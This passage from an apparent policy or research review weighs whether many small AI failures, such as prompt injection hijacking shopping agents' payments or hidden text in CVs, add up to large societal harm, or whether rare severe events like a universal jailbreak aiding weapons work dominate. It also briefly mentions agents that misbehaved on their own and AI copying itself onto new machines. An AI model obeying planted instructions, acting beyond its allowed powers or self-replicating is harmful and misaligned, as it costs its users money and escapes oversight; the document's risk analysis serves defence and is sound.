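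Vredenburgh also doubts that governments would act in time. A precautionary rule forbids choices that carry a serious enough chance of grave harm. No single decision to deploy another AI system carries such a chance, though all the decisions together might. Vredenburgh was commenting on an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne about how humanity might survive powerful AI, and the three replied in the same journal, *Philosophy of AI*. They share the doubt about governments but argue that an ideal decision-maker would still stop deployment at some point, for two reasons. First, each year's deployment makes later ones harder to reverse, and the decision-maker should count this as part of the risk. Second, a steadily rising risk must eventually cross any fixed limit, even if nobody can say exactly when.

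Cappelen and colleagues add that their own model already covers slow harm because it spans very long periods. They imagine fairly weak AI systems driving humanity to extinction over hundreds of years. The two sides disagree about how to classify the danger and when caution should begin. Neither disputes that harm can accumulate, and neither estimates how quickly it would.

### Rare failures at a large scale

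Großmann raises a similar worry from the technical side. He argues that even near-perfect AI systems may not be good enough, because rare failures matter at scale. He discusses AI systems that depart from what people intended, whatever the cause, so attacks are only one example.

His first reason is repeated exposure. A system that fails once in a million uses fails a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day. This reason is stronger for attacks than for accidents, because accidents strike at random, while an attacker who finds a working prompt can reuse it on the most profitable targets. Still, exposure increases only the number of failures. At the earlier figure of $500 each, a thousand failures a day cost about $180 million a year, less than 1/500 of the threshold for large harm.

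The rest would have to come from Großmann's other two reasons. One is amplification, where a single failure can affect many other systems, for instance if an AI system copies itself onto new machines. The other is change over time. Competition may favour systems that perform well at the expense of doing what people intended, and some experiments with self-evolving agents suggest that such deviations can spread as the agents adapt. For example, a company's shopping agent might sell better because it asks for confirmation less often, pushing rivals to remove their own confirmation steps.

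Both mechanisms are credible, but Großmann does not estimate their size, and a factor of 500 is a lot for them to account for. Amplification also fits the single-event view at least as well as the accumulation view. If one failure copies itself onto 100,000 machines in a weekend, most people would call it one large incident.

Großmann considers the objection that approximate reliability may be good enough in practice. He agrees that many applications can tolerate errors, but repeats that rare failures can accumulate, spread and grow under competition. With this reply he shows that a low failure rate does not prove safety, but not that any particular rate is too high.

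Großmann gives a better answer to the objection that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects depend on how people and institutions use it. He accepts this but points out that institutions also respond to new incentives, and their responses can create new risks. Many offices rely on the effort of submitting a form to limit how many they receive. Sending hundreds of applications or legal filings was always possible but took a lot of work, and AI can reduce that work enough for the volume to overwhelm staff. An office might respond by requiring everyone to apply in person. That would stop the flood, but it would also shut out honest applicants who cannot travel. Such a flood can happen without an attack on any AI system, although jailbreaks could add to it where models refuse to write false claims.

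### Objections to the collapse story

Kasirzadeh answers two objections in the paper. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which grew from a regional health crisis into a worldwide economic one. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but it does little to show that the damage would be permanent, since most economies were growing again within about a year.

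The second objection is that the model is too complex to predict anything. Kasirzadeh sees the complexity as an advantage because it directs attention to monitoring how harms combine, and calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis. This research is reasonable, but until someone does it, the hypothesis remains a possibility of unknown likelihood. Kasirzadeh also sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than the decisive hypothesis, but that comparison doesn't help a reader who doubts both.

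Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more damaging criticism that people in the scenario hardly fight back. In Jedlička's reading, Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes a harmful process worse and leaves out feedback that slows it. History suggests that people resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for limits on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently, which would make a uniform worldwide decline unlikely.

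The charge about feedback is slightly unfair, since Kasirzadeh includes partial recoveries in the paper's chart and discusses in a note how corrective feedback weakens near a threshold. But it is right about the scenario, in which the main remedy, a universal basic income, fails and no company or government finds one that works. The omission matters particularly for attacks, because an attack has victims who complain and a method that engineers can study, whereas surveillance or job loss may continue for years without anyone treating it as an incident to investigate.

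Jedlička does not conclude that society would be safe, since resistance can turn violent and a backlash against AI could itself cause an upheaval. Jedlička also warns that past success at self-correction may partly be luck, and that humanity might not be as lucky with AI that surpasses human intelligence. So if the critique is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but the chance of large harm is not much lower.

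### A weaker version

The accumulation view is easier to defend if the final harm is large but recoverable. Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker reading, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", without developing it. Such a reading doesn't require permanent or worldwide damage, and it may not require a dramatic trigger. Overloading one country's benefits office would be enough. If the office can investigate 1,000 suspicious claims a week, it can keep up with 900, but at 1,100 its backlog grows by 100 every week.

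Li and colleagues defend a modest view of this kind for everyday AI use. They argue that the effect of small failures depends on more than their number, because the order of events matters and one event can change the effect of the next. For example, an assistant's request for personal information becomes more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant. They also accept that a later response can correct an earlier harm, and that lasting changes in people are not always bad. They conclude that these processes deserve study, but do not claim that repeated use of AI is harmful in general.

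*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides a related argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact so that the total is much worse than their sum, and the result will be a catastrophe. The same claims can be used to test the weaker version if "large societal harm" replaces "catastrophe" in the third. Attacks on AI systems clearly satisfy the first claim. The second lacks evidence, and Bales aims only to show that it is plausible enough to investigate. Bales also deliberately sets aside the ways AI might help defenders, so the argument cannot show that harm would grow faster than defence.

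One of Bales's examples shows that the total harm depends heavily on whether attacks make each other worse. The WannaCry cyberattack, which did not target AI, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, just short of the Cyber Monitoring Centre's lowest category. It would take about 54 such attacks to reach the top category, or fewer if each attack made the next more expensive.

The weaker version also has a disadvantage, because its supporters need to show that the harm is reasonably likely. Even a small probability is a reason to act when human survival is at stake, but a recoverable loss of $100 billion has to compete for attention with floods, recessions and ordinary fraud. The version about institutions is the most promising, because an office can stop functioning long before direct losses approach $100 billion.

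### What the view predicts

If small failures weaken a society, it should recover more slowly before it breaks. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues looked for this slowdown in the American Southwest between about 500 and 1300 (*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, 2021). Tree rings in old building timbers show when people felled each tree, so they provide a yearly record of construction. The researchers measured how closely each year's departure from the construction trend resembled the previous year's. The resemblance increases when a society recovers slowly, because the effects of a bad year last into the next.

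The resemblance rose for decades before four of the five major transformations in the record. Random series with similar fluctuations produced such a pattern only about 0.4% of the time. Two of the periods ended during poor years for maize, but people had come through worse years earlier in those periods without such a break. This is the best historical support for the idea that an ordinary shock can break a weakened society.

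The evidence is indirect, since felled trees are a rough guide to social stability and Scheffer and colleagues can only suggest what weakened these societies. The fifth transformation is also evidence against this view. It ended with the whole remaining farming population leaving the region during a severe downturn in the climate, without a clear warning pattern beforehand. *Distinctive patterns and signals at major environmental events and collapse zone boundaries*, a study of ecological collapse, likewise reports that indicators of slow recovery do not always rise before an abrupt change.

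For attacks on AI systems, the accumulation view makes several predictions that researchers could check:

- Recovery takes longer. A fraud desk that needed five days to clear 1,000 extra claims one year needs eight the next, with the same staff and tools.
- Bad months follow bad months more often, because the earlier damage has not healed.
- Organisations that suffer two kinds of failure at once, such as hijacked payments and forged claims, lose more than the two losses would add up to separately.
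- Organisations that face many attacks weaken faster than similar ones that face few. Without this comparison, budget cuts or staff shortages could explain the decline.

If attacks multiplied for several years while recovery times stayed level or fell, the view would lose much of its support, at least for the organisations in the data. But routine records might not show the weakness Vredenburgh describes, because the banks looked healthy until their reserves ran too low. Central banks now use stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a sudden shock. A government could test a benefits office in a similar way every year, by sending it a simulated wave of false claims at five times the usual volume and timing how long staff take to clear the backlog.

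## The view that society absorbs repeated failures

A benefits office that did badly in such a test would probably respond, perhaps by hiring investigators, having a person review the riskiest claims, or asking claimants to prove their identity at a post office. On the absorption view, such changes keep the harm from repeated failures bearable.

The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, as technologies that transform society, but over decades and under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as their median forecast, without giving probabilities.

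### What stands between a failure and the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect developers to build a model that nobody can misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, because that depends on what the sender does with it. They therefore want most defences to be placed where attacks reach their targets. If a criminal jailbreaks a model to write a phishing email, which is meant to trick an employee into giving away a password, the email still has to get past the mail filter, the browser's warnings and the employee's suspicion. Companies developed these defences, none of which depends on who or what wrote the email, against human criminals.

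The argument is more persuasive for jailbreaks than for prompt injection. When a shopping agent reads a malicious page and makes a payment on its own, no employee is there to become suspicious. The bank's checks remain, but the agent's owner has removed one layer of defence by using an agent.

The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* offers a similar explanation of why decades of hacking have caused plenty of damage but no catastrophe. Societies rarely leave human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines cancelled huge numbers of flights, but the planes already in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. Two attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, together cost more than $10 billion and disrupted critical services around the world, but those services recovered.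 This protection lasts only as long as organisations keep the backups. A benefits office that dismisses everyone who can process a claim by hand no longer has a manual backup if its computers fail.

### Slow adoption where mistakes are expensive

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to be slow to give AI dangerous amounts of power. In earlier research they collected about 50 examples of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as their risk of committing a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason for such caution is that complex models fail in ways that tests miss. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of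 its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting the doctor's own diagnosis.

If companies treat agents in the same way, an agent will have to handle $50 purchases reliably before anyone trusts it with $50,000. The most damaging attacks would then become possible only after years of experience with small ones. The sepsis tool fits this argument poorly, however, because hospitals were already using it when outsiders discovered how badly it worked.

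Competition can also reward caution. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was careful and became the leader in safety. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor believe differences in safety helped cause these results.

They recommend resilience as the main policy, meaning governments and companies prepare to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Examples include early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, and giving defenders good AI tools. Most of these measures would be useful whatever happens to AI. These measures would also help against attacks nobody has thought of yet, which training a model on known attacks may not do.

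### What the view's supporters concede

Narayanan and Kapoor describe one case in which adaptation failed. Social media companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, and neither the market nor regulators did much about the resulting harms. They suggest that cars differ because people can easily tell when a car has crashed but can hardly ever trace a social harm to a particular feed. Attacks on AI could resemble either case. A customer notices a stolen $500, but an applicant who loses a job to a candidate who hid text in a CV never finds out.

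They also expect AI to cause or worsen large harms, including lost social trust, inequality and mass surveillance, so their disagreement with Kasirzadeh is narrower than it looks. They think such harms could be extremely serious but are unlikely to threaten human existence, and they blame ordinary commercial and political interests more than attackers. Someone could accept all of this and still believe that society will still be able to absorb the harm from attacks on AI systems.

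They later made this view more conditional. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they point out that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. They also recall that society's adjustment to internet worms was painful, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

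By September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks. They were responding mainly to agents that misbehaved without an outside attacker, but limiting what an agent can do when an attacker fools it also depends on companies taking basic precautions. They still think these incidents partly support their view, because the public learned of the misbehaviour and reacted fiercely while the harm was small.

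In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and that institutions need serious reform. Their position is now closer to the view that society can absorb the harm if it prepares than to the view that it will absorb it.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, explain what preparing would involve. They separate measures that change what AI can do or who can get it, such as safety training and release restrictions, from measures that reduce the harm once a capability is in circulation. They call the latter adaptation. Harm follows a chain in which somebody uses AI in a dangerous way, something bad happens as a result, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can break the chain in three places, which a hijacked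 payment illustrates:

- Avoid. Payment companies refuse accounts to sellers they cannot identify, so a thief has nowhere to send the money and less reason to attack.
- Defend. The thief plants the hidden text anyway, but the agent cannot pay a new seller without its owner's approval.
- Remedy. The owner approves the payment by mistake, and the bank recovers the money or refunds it.

None of these measures has to work very well by itself. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence stops half of the rest and the bank recovers half of the stolen money, the final loss falls by seven-eighths. This assumes that the measures fail independently, but an attack convincing enough to win the owner's approval may also convince the bank that the payment was genuine.

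Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting, which means repeatedly identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it into practice and measuring the result. They acknowledge that this can be slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. It is also harder to determine what part AI played in a harm than to link smoking to disease. The framework helps people find places to intervene, but they do not claim that any particular measure works, or that all of them together would be enough.

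Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, has since extended this approach to disasters in which regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly or impossible, and argues that the impossible cases call for investment in resilience now. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have founded a research organisation, STABL, that plans to measure the harms and benefits of AI and propose ways to make society more resilient. Practical preparation seems to be lagging. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), Nick Leiserson, who runs the institute's cybersecurity centre, told two congressional subcommittees that American institutions need strengthening against AI-enabled cyberattacks.

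### SQL injection

Supporters of the absorption view can point to older attacks that once looked just as threatening, such as SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases, and many early websites built each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If the command was "find the customer with this name", an attacker could type a name followed by a few symbols and "or 1 equals 1". The database would treat the extra words as part of the command and, since 1 always equals 1, return every customer.

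Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but David C recounts that it peaked only around 2010, when most sites that depended on SQL still had no proper protection. In 2009 American prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez and two accomplices with using it to steal more than 130 million payment card numbers. After a decade of such breaches, programming tools began to offer safe methods by default, and the attack is now rare on websites.

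The safe method is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, then sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank, so the text never becomes part of the command.

This history supports the absorption view because websites survived, commerce moved online and the attack declined. It also shows that a complete fix can take many years to spread. Even in 2023, criminals used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

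### Spam and online fraud

Nobody found a complete fix for spam. By 2012, spammers were sending about 100 billion emails a day, and email providers blocked the overwhelming majority before they reached even a junk folder (Conversable Economist, *The Economics of Spam*, 2012). Rao and Reiley estimated in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that spammers and the sellers they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, or about $5.50 per million messages. Filters work well enough because spam is barely profitable and people usually delete the messages that get through.

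Spam still cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, or a little over $60 per person, by Rao and Reiley's estimate. Americans lost about $100 for each dollar that spam brought in worldwide. The costs included wasted time, filtering services and extra servers. Email required more than five times the server capacity it would otherwise need, according to a passage quoted in *The economics of spam* (Hern 2012). The yearly cost in this one country was almost a fifth of the $100 billion threshold for large harm, even though most people would call spam a nuisance that society has learned to live with.

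Payment fraud followed a similar course for some years. In *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), Anderson and colleagues repeated their 2012 study and found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a share of all payments. They also concluded that it would make economic sense to spend less on anticipating cybercrime, for example on antivirus software, and more on responding to it.

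Newer figures differ by country. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, counted about £1.28 billion in payment fraud in 2019 and £1.17 billion in 2024, a substantial fall after inflation. In the United States, the losses that victims reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $20.9 billion in 2025. More complete reporting may explain some of that sixfold rise, but the economy grew far less over the same period. The British figures cover fraud through banks and cards, where institutions can block payments, while the American ones include investment scams in which victims often send cryptocurrency payments that nobody can reverse. So losses from online fraud have held steady in some places and grown fast where victims have less protection.

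### Which history fits prompt injection better

| | SQL injection | Spam | Prompt injection against an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete technical fix | Yes | No | None known |
| Person sees the attack before it does harm | Rarely | Usually | Often not |
| Usual cost of an attack that gets through | Up to a whole database | A few seconds | Anything from nothing to whatever the agent's tools allow |
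| Outcome | Rare on websites after a decade of breaches | A lasting but bearable cost | Still open |

The comparison with SQL injection is less comforting, because prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query. David C fears that companies will build AI into most of their applications before they have dealt with this weakness, and that a wave of breaches like those from SQL injection may follow. He advises against using a language model in any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Following this advice would limit the harm without a technical breakthrough, but companies would have to give up a product that may work well nearly all the time.

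Spam is better evidence for the absorption view because it shows that a partial defence can be enough. But a partial defence works only if attacks bring in very little money. Suppose 100,000 shopping agents read a poisoned web page before anyone removes it, 0.4% of them obey it, and each pays the attacker $500. The attacker collects $200,000. A defence that makes the agents ten times harder to fool reduces this to $20,000, which is still too good a return on one web page to deter the attacker. If the agents' owners also cap payments to unfamiliar sellers at $20, the attacker gets $800. Fraudsters have to pay for stolen accounts and other services, so many would probably give up at that level.

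Large email providers saw so much mail that they could recognise a new spam campaign early. Defenders of AI systems have a similar advantage, because a few developers now process a large share of the world's prompts. Reiley and Rao note in *The Economics of Spam*, an earlier version of the same research, that filtering was cheaper at a large scale, which helped to concentrate email among a few providers. If defending AI agents has the same effect, more of society will depend on the same few models. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that attackers could then exploit one weakness everywhere, as worms once did with Microsoft Windows.

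### Who pays while society adapts

A society can absorb losses that ruin some of its members. SQL injection took a decade or more to decline, and during that time the people whose data leaked were mostly customers who had no say in how the websites worked. Similarly, a company that deploys an AI agent gets the savings, while its customers may bear the losses. A large bank can spread the cost of refunds over millions of accounts, but a school whose agent leaks its pupils' records has no security team and cannot undo the leak.

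Who bears the losses also affects how quickly safety improves. Narayanan and Kapoor describe industries from steamboats to meatpacking in which companies neglected safety while others bore the consequences, until regulation made the companies pay. In September 2026 they argued that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. Without such a rule, the feedback that the absorption view relies on may never reach the people who could act on it.

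Figures for losses may leave out much of the cost of attacks. Suppose 200 million people each spend one minute a day checking what their agents have done. At $20 an hour, their time is worth about $24 billion a year. That is nearly a quarter of the threshold for large harm, and more than 1,300 times the $18 million in direct losses from the illustrative sum at the start of this report. The agents could still be worth using if they save more than a minute a day. But even when few attacks succeed, the precautions may cost far more than the thefts.

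### Whether AI spreads faster than the defences

The absorption view holds only if defences improve at least as fast as exposure grows. If the number of tasks agents carry out doubles every year, the average loss per task has to halve every year to keep total losses constant. After five years, it would have to be 1/32 of its starting level.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption includes an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. That evidence is now old and has little bearing on agents. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. RAND, an American research institute, says governments, including the US government, are rapidly integrating AI into systems from administration to defence. It expects AI misbehaviour,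 from minor mistakes to physical damage, to become a permanent risk for companies and countries.

The speed at which AI agents spread matters less if most of them do low-stakes tasks. A hundred million agents that compare hotel prices expose society to less harm than a thousand that can approve benefit payments. The greater danger is that companies will give agents such powers as quickly as they adopted chatbots. SQL injection peaked about twelve years after it was first described. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, so the same interval would put its peak around 2034. The pattern may not repeat, but a few years with little harm would not show that society had adapted.

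AI might also change too fast for this reasoning to hold. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the normal-technology framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. Defenders could use such AI too, but past rates of adaptation would no longer be much of a guide.

### Signs that society is absorbing the attacks

If the absorption view is right, losses per thousand agent transactions should fall over time, even if total losses rise because people use agents more. Payment fraud followed this pattern between Anderson and colleagues' two studies. Researchers would have to count refunds and the time people spend on security checks as well as stolen money. Otherwise, a bank could appear to reduce losses by making its customers do more work.

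If this view is right, a widely reported attack on shopping agents should also lead other companies with similar agents to tighten payment limits within months and keep them tight after the news fades. Insurers could check this from the questions they ask customers each year. Agents with greater powers should arrive only after agents with lesser powers have built up a good record. The gap between well-defended banks and poorly defended schools should narrow as safe defaults reach ordinary software.

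Supporters of this view need to say in advance how long society should take to adapt, because otherwise they can explain away any bad year as part of the transition. Five years would be reasonable for payments, where the case for absorption should be strongest because companies can measure losses daily and change limits overnight. If losses per transaction were still rising after five years while operators kept giving their agents more power, that case would be weak.

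## The view that a few severe failures outweigh the many small ones

On the single-event view, most of the danger lies in a few severe failures. Falling losses per transaction would not be very reassuring if a single attack in the sixth year cost more than all the earlier ones combined. Arithmetic supports this view. If a minor failure costs less than $100,000, it takes more than a million of them to do $100 billion of harm, and each one gives somebody a chance to notice and respond. One severe failure might do as much damage before anyone responds.

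### One decisive event

The idea is stated most clearly in work on human extinction. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Greaves 2023, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*). Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as understanding catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events whose total effect is bad.

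Greaves argues that "potential" is best understood as expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. A catastrophe is then an event that removes a large fraction of that value, perhaps half or 90%. Greaves's reason is that if "potential" meant the best future still possible, a worldwide dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would not count as a catastrophe, because a good future would remain possible.

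Ord's definition also fits slow harm better than it appears to. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord dating a slow disaster such as climate change to its point of no return. By that rule, the decisive event could be the last of ten thousand small steps. The definition determines when the catastrophe happens, but not what caused it. Large societal harm is also a far lower threshold than the loss of humanity's future, so the single-event view of attacks on AI needs its own evidence.

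### Why developers concentrate on severe misuse

AI developers have built their main safety policies around severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is explicitly not comprehensive and focuses on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most. Anthropic (2026) calls it a voluntary framework, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

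*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels of ability at which three companies promise stronger safeguards. For biological weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Anthropic's lower threshold is similar. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if its help adds expected harm "at severe scale". All three companies have in mind a person or small group who could not do the damage unaided. One working jailbreak might supply what such people lack, and the resulting harm, unlike a financial loss, could not be refunded.

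These policies show what developers fear most, but they are not evidence that small failures add up to little harm. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks also covers a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, which could mean many small ones.

### From attacker effort to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could argue that jailbreaks leave the risk of severe misuse acceptably low. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer and runs as follows:

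1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that an attacker would need answered. A red team, meaning people paid to defeat the safeguards, tries to get answers, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer adds time for the accounts an attacker would lose to bans.
2. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they would persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time with an unprotected model.
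3. The developer adds the red team's evasion time to the attacker's schedule. The longer the project takes, the more attackers give up.
4. The developer calculates the expected harm, subtracts what would happen without the model, and compares the difference with a limit.

In symbols, the expected yearly harm is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards work by delaying p. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, progress that took r/Q days with an unprotected model now takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent getting r requests past the safeguards.

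Suppose a project needs 100 AI requests and a person can make five a day, so it takes 20 days. If safeguards add half a day of jailbreaking to each request, the project takes 70 days. Suppose also that 20 people a year try, and that half of them would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 70. If 1% of those who finish succeed, and each success does $10 billion of damage, the safeguards reduce expected harm from $1 billion a year to $200 million, ignoring the few who would succeed without AI.

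Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets any request answered as if the model had no safeguards. The extra 50 days disappear, and expected harm rises by $800 million, back to $1 billion. That increase is more than 40 times the yearly cost of the 36,500 minor failures in the illustrative calculation at the start. The inputs are invented, but they show how one jailbreak could outweigh tens of thousands of hijacked payments.

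Clymer and colleagues rely on a fast response to this danger. In their example, the developer keeps testing after release and has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed months of work. The researchers acknowledge that the one-month deadline is arbitrary and that their simulation is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also assume that the jailbreak does not attract more attackers, which seems optimistic for one that spreads on social media.

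The argument is much weaker when an attacker needs only a few requests. If a project needs three answers and each takes half a day of jailbreaking, the safeguards add a day and a half, which would deter almost nobody. The attacker may also finish before the developer knows about the attack. Clymer and colleagues concede that their case is "difficult to justify" for such harms and leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. The single-event view is most persuasive here, because safeguards that slow down each request do little to stop an attacker who needs only a few.

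Even so, an attacker usually needs more than an answer from a model. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and find that language models help mainly with information, while other stages depend on materials and practised laboratory skill. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage. If a model raises the chance of passing one stage from 20% to 80%, the overall chance quadruples, but it may only go from one in 100,000 to four in 100,000. Alternative routes through some stages would make both figures higher. Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence too thin to quantify the expected harm, so there is no defensible estimate for the example that developers worry about most.

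### Thresholds set in expected harm

Anterola and colleagues do produce numbers for cyberattacks. They propose comparing companies' thresholds by converting each into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply yearly attempts, chance of success and harm per success, much as in the basic sum at the start. They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI and add up the results. Because the results share a unit, the total can include both a million small frauds and one attack on a power grid.

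Anterola and colleagues draw their evidence of AI models' ability to attack from a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to conquer. No model released before 2026 completed all 32. In tests of two models from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. The researchers propose that any success rate above zero, at a fixed computing budget, should trigger stronger safeguards.

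They estimate that giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime worldwide. Safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to bring this below $1 billion, a figure they borrow from state laws on catastrophic risk. Of these crimes, only those that required a jailbreak would count as attacks on AI systems.

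The breakdown counts against the single-event view. Phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware account for about 73% of the total, or $49.65 billion. More capable attackers, from ransomware gangs to governments, account for the remaining $18.25 billion. But Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs so that the baseline matched a global estimate of $500 billion, and they call the dominance of small attacks a modelling choice. They also assume that AI does not help defenders. If defensive AI prevented more than about 63% of the added harm from common attacks, the more capable attackers would account for the larger share.

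### Heavy-tailed losses

A better way to settle the proportions would be to look at the sizes of actual losses. Losses are heavy-tailed when a few very large cases make up much of the total. The usual model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x falls in proportion to x^(−α). The smaller the exponent α, the heavier the tail. When α is above 1, the largest 1% of cases hold this share of the total:

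0.01^(1 − 1/α)

| Exponent α | How much rarer a loss of ten times the size is | Share of the total held by the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 10% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 22% |
| 1.1 | 13 times | 66% |
| 0.74 | 5.5 times | No fixed share |

When the exponent is below 1, larger losses contribute more to total harm than smaller ones. At 0.74, losses ten times larger are only 5.5 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size contributes about 1.8 times as much harm as the step below. The average never settles, because a new record loss eventually pulls it up. The total is typically only a few times the largest loss, however many cases one collects. Above 1, each step contributes less than the one before, though the largest cases can still account for most of the total.

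### What studies of cyber losses have found

In an early study, *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) examined how many people's identity records each data breach exposed and found an exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1. The exponent was the same for different types and sizes of organisation. Because it is below 1, the running total grows faster than time. At 0.7, doubling the period multiplies the number of records exposed by about 2.7.

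*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) reports less stable results. For breaches caused by hacking, the exponent fell from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015, so the tail became much heavier. But the very largest breaches were smaller than a pure Pareto distribution would predict. A Pareto curve with an upper limit fitted well, but so did a lognormal curve, whose tail eventually thins out faster than a pure Pareto's, and there was not enough data to tell which of the two was correct.

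The most recent study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), uses insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. The researchers used a language model to identify claims that shared a cause, and found more than 150 events with at least two victims each. They estimated a tail exponent of 0.74. They also could not rule out a lognormal distribution, but kept the pure Pareto because they wanted a worst case.

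All three studies find a heavy tail, but they don't settle whether it stays heavy for the largest events, which matter most to the single-event view. None measures money directly. The first two count records, and Henderson and colleagues count victims as a stand-in for economic loss. Larger breaches tend to cost less per record, so the tail is probably thinner in dollars. If a breach ten times larger costs only four times as much, a tail exponent of 0.7 in records becomes about 1.16 in dollars, and the largest 1% of breaches account for roughly half the total cost.

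The evidence above concerns conventional incidents. A comparable estimate for attacks on AI systems would require individual loss figures for a hundred or more attacks, including those too small to make the news. Totals are not enough because they don't show how losses are distributed. The FBI's 2025 figures for AI-related complaints work out to an average loss of about $40,000, but that average could come from thousands of similar losses or from a few enormous ones.

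### What a heavy tail leaves out

A heavy tail among recorded events does not prove that severe events cause most of the harm. Henderson and colleagues expect an event 100 times the size of the MOVEit breach, costing up to $200 billion, about once every 206 years, which averages about $1 billion a year. If their exponent held for every event from $2 billion to $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, those events would cost an average of about $20 billion a year. That is a small part of the $500 billion that Anterola and colleagues take as the yearly cost of all cybercrime, including spending on defence.

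The fitted curve may underestimate how often large events happen. It predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit about every 28 years, but if MOVEit cost $1 billion, a catalogue of past events contains nine such events since 1998. Multiplying the average by nine gives about $190 billion, which is below the $500 billion estimate but within its range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Henderson and colleagues point out that 82% of the catalogue's losses occurred between 1998 and 2004, so the recent rate is lower.

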